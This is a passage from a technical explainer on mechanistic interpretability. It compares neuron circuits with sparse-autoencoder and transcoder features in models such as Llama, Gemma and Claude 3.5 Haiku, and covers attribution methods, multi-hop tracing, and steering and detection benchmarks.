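$$\mathrm{IG} = (v - v')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')} .$$

With $n = 10$, the slope in the example is 0 at the first three points (1.3, 1.6 and 1.9) and 1 at the other seven. The average is 0.7 and the score is 2.1, close to the real effect. More points would improve the estimate, but each one requires another backward pass. Marks et al. and Arora et al. both used ten points.

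### Freezing part of the model

Another approach is to simplify the model until the slope at a single point is informative. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, do this with rules from an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks, layer-wise relevance propagation. They run the model as usual, then treat some of its intermediate numbers as constants while computing the slopes:

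- in RMSNorm, the length by which the vector is divided;
- in SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1, that factor;
- in attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes.

The normalisation step shows what this achieves. The vector $(4, 3)$ has length 5, so if the next layer uses only the first coordinate after division by the length, the output is $4/5 = 0.8$. For simplicity, we compare each coordinate with zero, so its score is its value times its slope. The ordinary slope for the first coordinate is only 0.072, because raising that coordinate also raises the length. The first coordinate therefore scores about 0.29 and the second about −0.29, which add up to zero although the output is 0.8. If we freeze the length at 5, the first coordinate has a slope of 0.2 and a score of 0.8, and the second has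 a score of 0, so the scores add up to the output.

RelP is still an approximation. The frozen version correctly predicts that setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the output by 0.8, but it does not predict that setting the second to zero raises the output from 0.8 to 1.

Gated MLPs multiply two expressions together, so RelP adds a rule that halves the slope whenever it passes through such a product. If $x = 3$ enters both factors of $x \cdot 2x$, the output is 18 but the slope is 12, so without this rule the score would be $3 \cdot 12 = 36$, twice the output. RelP takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes ten.

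Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against real interchange interventions on 100 prompts for indirect-object identification, the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores correlated with the real effects at 0.006, and RelP scores at 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

When Arora and colleagues ranked Llama's neurons by RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the results only slightly for features of the MLP outputs and not at all for features of the residual stream, so the gap between neurons and features closed. RelP affects only the choice of units, because the researchers scored the finished circuit on the original model. The result also held when they had no counterpart sentences and compared each unit's value with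 zero.

On a standard benchmark for finding circuits, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and attribution patching had the same average error on Llama 3.1 (0.08 across five tasks). The choice of scoring method seems to matter more when the units are small.

### What each change contributed

Neither change closed the gap by itself. With MLP activations and integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the other change by repeating Marks and colleagues' original comparison on Pythia-70M, but ranking the units by RelP. They still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, whereas about 100 features explained most of it. RelP improved the neuron circuits, but most of the gap remained.

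The claim that neurons need much larger circuits than learned features was substantive, since anyone can test it by counting. It turned out to be wrong for agreement in Llama, and much of the earlier evidence for it was due to where and how researchers had measured the neurons. The earlier counts are correct for the coordinates and scoring method that Marks and colleagues used, but they are not facts about neurons in the strict sense.

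It is less certain how closely neurons match learned features in performance. In Gemma 2, Arora and colleagues describe the MLP activations as competitive with SAEs and approaching their performance, a weaker claim than they make for Llama. The difference may come partly from the SAEs used. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to only one word and deleted them one at a time. With Llama Scope features, the word returned to within twice its previous rank among the model's predictions in 96% to 98% of cases, as if other features had made up for the loss. Features from Gemma Scope, a similar collection for the Gemma models, were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that this is because the two collections were trained differently. If they are right, the results of a comparison that uses Llama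 Scope reflect that collection as well as learned features in general.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a fairly simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also traced one with an intermediate step. They gave 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

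Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined raw scores of the model's five most likely next tokens. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset. After this, 257 neurons remained for the Dallas question, each with a short description that a language model had written in an earlier project. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

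| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various Texas locations |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The intermediate state is in the fourth group, which has one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21. To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model favoured the capitals of other states instead. Scaling four of the other groups also changed the model's first choice in the way their labels suggest, but scaling the "state" group did not change it.

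They then took the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. Scaling this one neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas, on most of the questions. This is good evidence that the model computes the state as an intermediate step, because we would expect it to answer "Texas" if the second step failed.

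### The same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features. Their method, explained in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), builds a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP layers. Each of the transcoder's features takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the resulting graph shows that the model first determines that Dallas is in Texas, then combines "Texas" with "say a capital" to arrive at Austin.

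Arora and colleagues call it striking that their six groups match the Haiku study's categories despite the different model and units. But the match is partly due to selection, because they knew the earlier categories and chose 23 of 257 neurons based on their descriptions. The steering results are better evidence, since labelling neurons conveniently would not by itself make the model name another state's capital. However, the researchers chose the steering factor separately for each group.

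Without the words "neuron" and "feature", the two accounts make much the same claim: the model represents the state before it produces the capital, and changing that representation changes the answer. But the accounts describe different models, so their agreement doesn't show that the two decompositions would agree on the same model. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never reported the most direct comparison, which would apply the same tracing method to neurons instead of transcoder features. They reported only a version that selected neurons by activation strength.

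The two studies also traced antonyms, and their accounts may differ here. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment on the prompt "the opposite of small is" in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the values that represented "antonym" with those that represented "synonym". Haiku then wrote "little" instead of "large". Arora and colleagues traced 54 prompts in nine languages through Llama's neurons. They found neurons for particular languages, for meanings such as "hot" and for scales such as temperature, but no single neuron that represented the antonym relation across all the prompts. Llama might spread the relation over a group of neurons or handle the task differently from Haiku. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could look for a set of Llama's neurons that switches the answer from "large" to "little".

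### What equal scores leave open

Equal size and faithfulness don't establish that a circuit of neurons and a circuit of features in the same model describe one mechanism in different terms.

Faithfulness compares averages, so two circuits can score the same while disagreeing about individual sentences. Suppose the full model has $m = 4$ on each of two sentences and the fully ablated model has $m = 0$. A neuron circuit that gives 2 and 6 and a feature circuit that gives 6 and 2 both have a faithfulness of 1, although they disagree about both sentences. Even if they agreed on every sentence, they might depend on different parts of the network. The small networks in the previous section showed that many circuits can fit the same behaviour.

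The scores also don't measure the contribution of components that the test leaves intact. When Arora and colleagues ablate MLP neurons, attention still works, and it carries information from "secretaries" past "near the cars" to the verb's position. A circuit of 200 neurons can therefore have a faithfulness near 1 without explaining how the subject's grammatical number reaches that position.

The circuits are partly similar in content. In the task with the prepositional phrase, Arora and colleagues found middle-layer neurons for the subject's number, both at the subject and at the preposition after it, and late-layer neurons for the verb's number at the last word. Marks and colleagues had traced agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M and found features that detect the subject's number and others that promote the matching verb form. Their circuit also contains features that detect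 the start of the clause and help move the number information to its end. Arora and colleagues mention number at the preposition but no detectors of this kind. This difference could come from the models, the sentences or the units, and comparing circuit sizes can't show which.

A direct test would use a single model. One could silence Llama's plural-subject neurons and check whether the corresponding features also turn off, then suppress those features and check whether the verb changes as it did when the neurons were silenced. If both interventions had the same effects, that would be much stronger evidence of equivalence than a match in size.

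### Error terms and missing descriptions

The SAE circuits also had an advantage because Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, let them include the remainder that an SAE fails to reconstruct if its attribution score was high enough. In Llama, the remainder at one layer and one token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, but it counts as one unit. Marks and colleagues warn that such units can't be fairly compared with neurons. In their tests, removing the remainders in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage than removing those in the residual stream.

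Neurons have no remainder, since they are the numbers the model uses. The case for neurons is therefore somewhat stronger than a tie in circuit size suggests, because the feature circuits could include remainders, which are large uninterpreted units, and the neuron circuits matched them without any. It would help to know how many of the units in each feature circuit were remainders. A circuit of 200 features and an equally faithful one of 150 features and 50 remainders look the same on a graph of faithfulness against size, but the second leaves much more unexplained.

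Neurons are harder to describe, which counts in favour of learned features. Marks and colleagues asked paid raters to judge both neurons and features, and the raters found the features significantly more interpretable. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better automatic descriptions of neurons and ways to group them.

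Their own results show that a neuron's description can miss part of what the neuron does. They gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution score depended on the last digit of the sum. For one neuron in layer 21, a randomly chosen problem with a sum ending in 1 scored higher than a randomly chosen problem with any other ending 99.9% of the time. The neuron's automatic description says that it responds to the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, for sums ending in 7, has a description about years in US presidential history and historical timelines. Both descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, but no one reading them would expect these neurons to play a role in addition.

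Learned features don't avoid this problem entirely. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a unit to keep their agreement circuit small enough to label by hand, which left 86 units with a faithfulness of 0.21. The part they could describe in full therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues likewise grouped and labelled only 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit.

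## Transcoder features matched with single neurons

Finding out whether neurons and learned features describe one mechanism requires comparing them in the same model. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same answers twice in one model, once through its neurons and once through the features of a transcoder (a dictionary that imitates an MLP layer), and then compared the two circuits. For many of the features in the transcoder circuit, the neuron circuit contained a neuron that responded to the same text, promoted the same next words and had similar connections.

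This raises the question of what a transcoder adds to the neurons it imitates, since researchers adopted transcoders as an alternative to neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced them partly because circuits traced through neurons seemed to become intractably large, but Arora and colleagues have since found small circuits of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the question in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

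### One neuron, two units

In these models a neuron's activation is a product. If $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, then

$$a = f(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up}\cdot x,$$

where $f$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since $u$ can be positive or negative, so can $a$. With $g = 3$ and $u = 3$ the activation is about 9, and with $g = 3$ and $u = -3$ it is about −9. The layer multiplies $a$ by the neuron's column of $W_{out}$, so activations of opposite sign push the output in opposite directions.

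They also respond to different inputs. When $g$ is large and positive, $f(g)$ is close to $g$, and

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

The activation is strongly positive when $x$ points along $w_{gate} + w_{up}$ and strongly negative when it points along $w_{gate} - w_{up}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, so they count each neuron as two units, each with one input direction and one output direction. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so it has 20,480 units.

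Neurons are rarely exactly zero, whereas most features are zero for any given token. To compare them on equal terms, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons for each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. This makes the pruned layer a narrow transcoder without separate training.

### When a feature counts as a neuron

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, $(3, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with $(1, 0)$ and 0.32 with $(0, 1)$. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, after the split by sign.

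Such a match is very unlikely to be an accident, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But it isn't an exact copy, since at a cosine of 0.7 only half of one vector's squared length lies along the other's direction.

In most of the transcoders, the well-matched features form a separate cluster, which makes the cutoff less arbitrary. Data on when features and neurons are active also support a cutoff near 0.7. For a sample of features whose output directions closely matched a neuron's, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked how well the neuron predicted when the feature was active. They used the AUC, the probability that the neuron has a higher activation on a random token where the feature is active than on a random token where it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5. When the cosine between the feature's and the neuron's input directions was between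 0.7 and 0.85, the median AUC was about 0.98. When it was between 0.5 and 0.7, the median was only about 0.66, although just 15 features fell in that range.

Even a feature that matches a single neuron well is more selective than that neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matched feature was active about a third as often as its neuron was among the 32 strongest neurons.

### How common the matches are

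Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of the activity. The table gives both shares for the four sizes of Gemma 3. The first two columns of percentages come from one layer, two thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7.

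| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The overlap seems to grow steadily with model size on the looser count, but not on the stricter one. We would also expect some growth in the dictionary column, because the 27B model has three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model and its dictionary is no larger. Outside the Gemma 3 family, neuron features made up 51% to 55% of late activations on the stricter count in three Qwen models, 34% in Llama 3.1 8B and 14% in the smallest Qwen model.

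Transcoder features match single neurons less often in early layers. In the first third of the layers, at most a third of the features in the traced circuits were neuron features, even with the looser cutoff. In the last third of the layers, the share was at least 40% for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

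Templeton and colleagues reported that 82% of their features had no closely correlated neuron, which conflicts with these figures less than it seems to. They counted features, and most features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's dictionaries match no neuron either. The earlier study also used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers.

### The right output for the wrong reason

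A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that replaces each coordinate with its absolute value, and they learned the correct rule. But when one particular input, with its first three coordinates equal to 1, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that detected that input and produced the whole answer at once, although the layer has no such feature. This happens only when the input is repeated and feature activity is penalised, because memorising a common input lets the transcoder handle it with fewer active features.

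A version with three coordinates shows what goes wrong. Suppose a single transcoder feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to all three outputs. On $(1, 1, 1)$, the transcoder gives $(1, 1, 1)$, which matches the layer. If we set the first coordinate to zero, the layer gives $(0, 1, 1)$ but the transcoder gives $(0, 0, 0)$.

One can detect the error without changing the input much. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of slopes that says how much each output coordinate changes for a small change in each input coordinate. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the layer and the transcoder have the Jacobians

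$$J_{layer} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{trans} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of two such matrices, each treated as a list of numbers. Here it is $3/(\sqrt3\cdot 3) \approx 0.58$, although the outputs are identical.

In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian alignment between a public transcoder and the MLP layer was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the features matched with single neurons, and fell to about 0.05 when they kept only the unmatched features. Late layers of the larger Gemma models showed a similar pattern, except that the unmatched features contributed more in the last few layers, for unclear reasons. The layer's own neurons, pruned to the same number of active units, did as well as the transcoder or better.

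Olah gives a reason not to expect perfect alignment. If one real feature uses ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian should have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that a good explanation can leave out. This could explain a score well below 1, but it explains the unmatched features less well, because a dictionary that had found the real feature should capture the large component. However, the test suits neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term for each neuron.

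### Which features return after retraining

If a feature belongs to the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as stable if the second transcoder had a feature whose input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the original. They ran this test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders with 32,000 to one million features.

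The number of stable features grew much more slowly than the dictionary size, from 9,800 in the smallest dictionary to 22,000 in the largest. Many of the stable features in the largest dictionary were not neuron features, even though their total was close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. Neuron features made up 7,600 of the 9,800 stable features in the smallest dictionary but only 10,500 of the 22,000 in the largest.

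The outcome also depends on how the transcoder switches features off. Those dictionaries used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Another method, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold. With about 262,000 features, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features didn't match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these features but don't explain them.

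It weakens their case that neuron features are the only consistent structure a transcoder learns. They measured Jacobian alignment separately for matched and unmatched features only on JumpReLU transcoders, while the close link between stability and neurons appeared in TopK ones. So they haven't shown, for either method, that the unmatched features are both unstable and unfaithful. But stability doesn't prove that a feature is faithful. All these dictionaries were trained on the same text, so a phrase frequent enough to be worth memorising in one run will be just as frequent in the next. Retraining on different text would be a better test.

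How closely features match neurons also depends on where the features start. In a TopK dictionary, neuron features ended training at right angles to their random initial directions, while the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Many unmatched features may therefore partly reflect their random start. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started every feature at a neuron's input direction, 92% of features still had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron's input direction after training, compared with 11% from a random start. With 32 active features, starting from neurons raised the reconstruction error slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209 of the variance, and lowered the output divergence. Two researchers could therefore train almost equally good dictionaries for the same layer and disagree about how much its features resemble neurons.

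A failure to match doesn't show that a transcoder has found something new, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate one of Gemma's. The two layers had the same design and number of neurons, so an exact copy was possible, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the new layer with a cosine above 0.7. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a test model whose true units are known and reports a similar limit for transcoders. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine of 0.709 with the true ones, even though its reconstruction error was only 1%. The average for a sparse autoencoder was 0.465.

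### What the dictionaries have and neurons lack

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's activations much better than pruned neurons do, even when a trained linear correction gives the neurons a lower output divergence. In Gemma 3 4B, uncorrected neurons had a reconstruction error above 100% of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average. Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but did not change the divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder captures does not affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, although the transcoders were not given a similar correction.

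Transcoder features and neurons differ most sharply on two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly, in a large sample of web text, contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for Gemma 3 4B's public transcoder and almost never for neurons.

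The check was necessary because the classification scores alone would not have shown the difference. Combinations of eight neurons in an early layer distinguished the phrases with an average AUC of about 0.98, even though no single neuron is devoted to a phrase. The gap varies between dictionaries. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the check for only 2.6% of phrases, while one trained with a different objective passed for 21.7%.

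A phrase detector may be a real unit that uses several neurons, or it may be the kind of memorised input that Olah described. Common phrases are the kind of input a sparse transcoder would benefit from memorising. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure how much the original model represents these features.

Neurons also become harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked which of the two another passage activated. When the passages came from the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as features. When they came from the whole range, neurons' scores fell noticeably more than features' scores did. This fits the earlier finding by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, that transcoder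 features are significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders. According to Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, learned features can have this problem too, since many sparse autoencoder features can be interpreted only when they are strongly active.

### Removing addition from Llama

Matched features for addition can be tested by intervention. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which respond to numbers at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed that setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In the larger of two public transcoders for this model, they then found 87 features that wrote to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 had output directions closely aligned with that of one of the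 neurons, and the other 24 did not.

| Contribution removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-aligned features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so at this level the two accounts agree on what the model needs for addition. The well-aligned features also responded to pairs of numbers much as their neurons did, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their response patterns.

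Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as by-products of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect. But removing the 63 well-aligned features alone causes less than a third of the total drop. These results make sense if both groups contribute to one signal. Suppose the model adds correctly whenever the signal is at least 4, the 63 features supply 6, and the other 24 supply 3. Removing the 24 leaves 6, which is enough. Removing the 63 leaves 3, which is slightly too little, and removing both groups leaves nothing. The weakly aligned features would then be poor copies of part of the neurons' work, which matter once the better copies are gone.

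### A "red" feature made of several neurons

In the second example, the transcoder may have found something that no single neuron represents. When Gemma 3 4B is given a prompt to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active. One also responds to "transparent", another to many colours, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted", so none of them means "red" by itself.

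Two transcoders for Gemma gave different accounts of this prompt. In the circuit from the public one, the only features at this layer related to these neurons were close matches to them, and the match for the first neuron had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". The output direction of one was roughly

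$$0.68\,n_{red/transparent} + 0.38\,n_{colour} + 0.15\,n_a + 0.09\,n_b ,$$

where each $n$ is a neuron's output direction and the last two neurons respond to similar strings of letters. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, while the first neuron alone has 0.73.

A simplified version shows how such a feature could separate what the neurons mix. Let $a_1$ be 1 only for "red" and "transparent", and let $a_2$ be 1 only for "red" and "blue". The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$ is then active only for "red". This description of the layer may be convenient, but it adds no prediction as long as both sides agree on what the neurons write.

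The two accounts make different predictions if the feature is supposed to be the mechanism. Suppose each neuron adds 1 to the score for the answer "red", and the feature adds 2. Both accounts predict a total of 2 for the Russian word. If we change the layer's input just enough to turn off the colour neuron, the neuron account predicts a score of 1, because the other neuron is still active, but the feature account predicts 0. Running the altered input through the layer would show which prediction is correct.

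This was one prompt in one model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary. But a broader measurement suggests that unmatched features are often related to neurons. When a feature in the public Gemma transcoder was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 strongest neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

### Which part of the dispute is verbal

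When a feature closely matches one neuron, an argument over which is the real unit is mostly about wording. For example, neuron 1938 and feature 10995 in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B match with an AUC of 0.9997, so people who disagree about which of them is the real unit will still expect nearly the same results. The disagreement is more substantive for looser matches. A feature that is active a third as often as its neuron leaves out the neuron's weaker activations, which may affect the model's output.

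The disagreement about unmatched features is entirely substantive. These features could be useful combinations of a few neurons, memorised pieces of the training text, or remnants of random initialisation. Retraining the dictionary on other text or changing the layer's input should give different results in each case, and the right explanation may well differ between features.

The existing tests can't settle this. Jacobian alignment is a first-order measure, so it covers only very small changes to the input, not the effects of ablating a feature or giving it a value from another input. Language models produced the interpretability scores, and people haven't checked them systematically. Nearly all the models tested are dense, meaning they use all of each MLP layer for every token. Many current open models instead send each token through a selection of small MLPs called experts. The experts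 together contain far more neurons. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, single neurons passed the two-word phrase check 20.1% of the time, so the advantage of dictionaries may be smaller there. Shabalin and Piotrowski did only preliminary work on cross-layer transcoders, the kind used to trace the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the two they examined, features that wrote more to later layers matched neurons less well.

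No reply to the study or independent replication of it seems to have appeared. An earlier forum post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, reports a similar observation from training a sparse MLP to imitate an MLP from a language model. Some of the sparse MLP's units copied the activations of the original neurons, and the post calls these units "neuron simulators". The other units were sparse and only somewhat monosemantic.

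## Steering and detection with neurons, learned features and trained directions

Researchers have also compared units by how useful they are for steering and detection. Steering means influencing what a model writes, for example getting it to write about red things. Someone who only wants to do that may not care whether a "red" feature is a real unit or a convenient sum of three neurons. Detection means working out from the activations whether a concept is present in a text. The comparisons also include trained directions, another kind of unit, which researchers compute from examples labelled for the concept. If one kind of unit worked much better than the rest, that might seem to show that it is the right one.

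### One vector, three descriptions

The simplest way to steer is to add a fixed vector $s$ to the residual stream. Let $w_j$ be the column of $W_{out}$ that belongs to neuron $j$, and $d_i$ the direction of dictionary feature $i$. Then one can usually write

$$s = \sum_j z_j\,w_j = \sum_i c_i\,d_i .$$

An MLP layer normally has more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, and most dictionaries have even more features. Combinations of either neurons or features can therefore produce almost any vector in many different ways.

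Suppose the stream has two coordinates. The model writes more about dogs as the first one grows and uses more French as the second one grows. Three neurons write $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (1, 1)$, and a dictionary has the features $d_1 = (1, 1)$ and $d_2 = (1, -1)$. To get more dogs and no more French, one adds

$$(2, 0) = 2w_1 = 2w_3 - 2w_2 = d_1 + d_2 .$$

The later layers receive the same numbers in each case, so the output is the same. Whether we call this steering by a direction, by neurons or by features is only a matter of wording.

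In practice, though, researchers mostly amplify one unit at a time. A researcher who finds neuron 1 can produce the desired change with it alone, but amplifying only the first dictionary feature adds $(2, 2)$, which produces French as well as dogs. A different dictionary with a feature along $(1, 0)$ would avoid this problem. The choice of unit therefore affects how easily researchers find a good vector and how many side effects that vector has, more than it affects which changes are possible.

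The translation takes more care when the size of the change depends on the input. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a fixed value $\alpha$, which adds $(\alpha - c)\,d$, where $c$ is the feature's ordinary activation on the token. Arora and colleagues multiplied neuron activations to turn "Austin" into "Texas", which also adds a different amount for each input.

### Five hundred concepts

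Most later work responds to the comparison in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. The methods that needed training were given 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

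Wu and colleagues scored detection by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The test passages included hard cases that contained a related word in another sense. For steering, they had the model respond to ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and evaluated it on the other five. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which gives extra weight to low ones. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

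| Method | Trained or chosen with labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | yes | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, matched by description | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, matched by examples | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
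| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small change to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for detection and steering together. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, which involves almost no training. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but it was tested only on 20 concepts and the smaller model.

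Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, but developers train chat models to follow instructions, so this result isn't evidence about a network's parts. Among the methods that change activations along a single direction, the trained ReFT-r1 did best. Difference in means beat the SAE features on around 60% of concepts. The benchmark didn't include single neurons.

The detection results depend heavily on how the SAE feature is chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose it, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. Most of the original gap therefore came from poor matching of features to descriptions, not from a lack of suitable features in the dictionary. The task also seems fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

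### Why a good detector can steer badly

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A probe is a direction trained to separate activations where a concept is present from those where it is absent, and this training does not require the direction to affect the network's output.

Let $c$ be 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $n$ be unrelated noise, and let the activations be $(c,\, c + n)$. The best probe is $(1, 0)$, which detects the concept perfectly because it excludes the noise. The difference in means is $(1, 1)$. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, adding the difference in means steers the network, but adding the probe's direction has no effect.

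SAEs also have two directions per feature, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one that the decoder uses to write it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives a version of this argument for steering with the decoder's direction.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detection in more depth, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks they had collected, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

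An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They could still make the information in the activations easier to find, especially when there is little data. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

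They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the five methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. This can lead to a worse choice if a method does well on the validation data by luck. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

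They expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, so they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE classifiers had no meaningful advantage on average under these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, the SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

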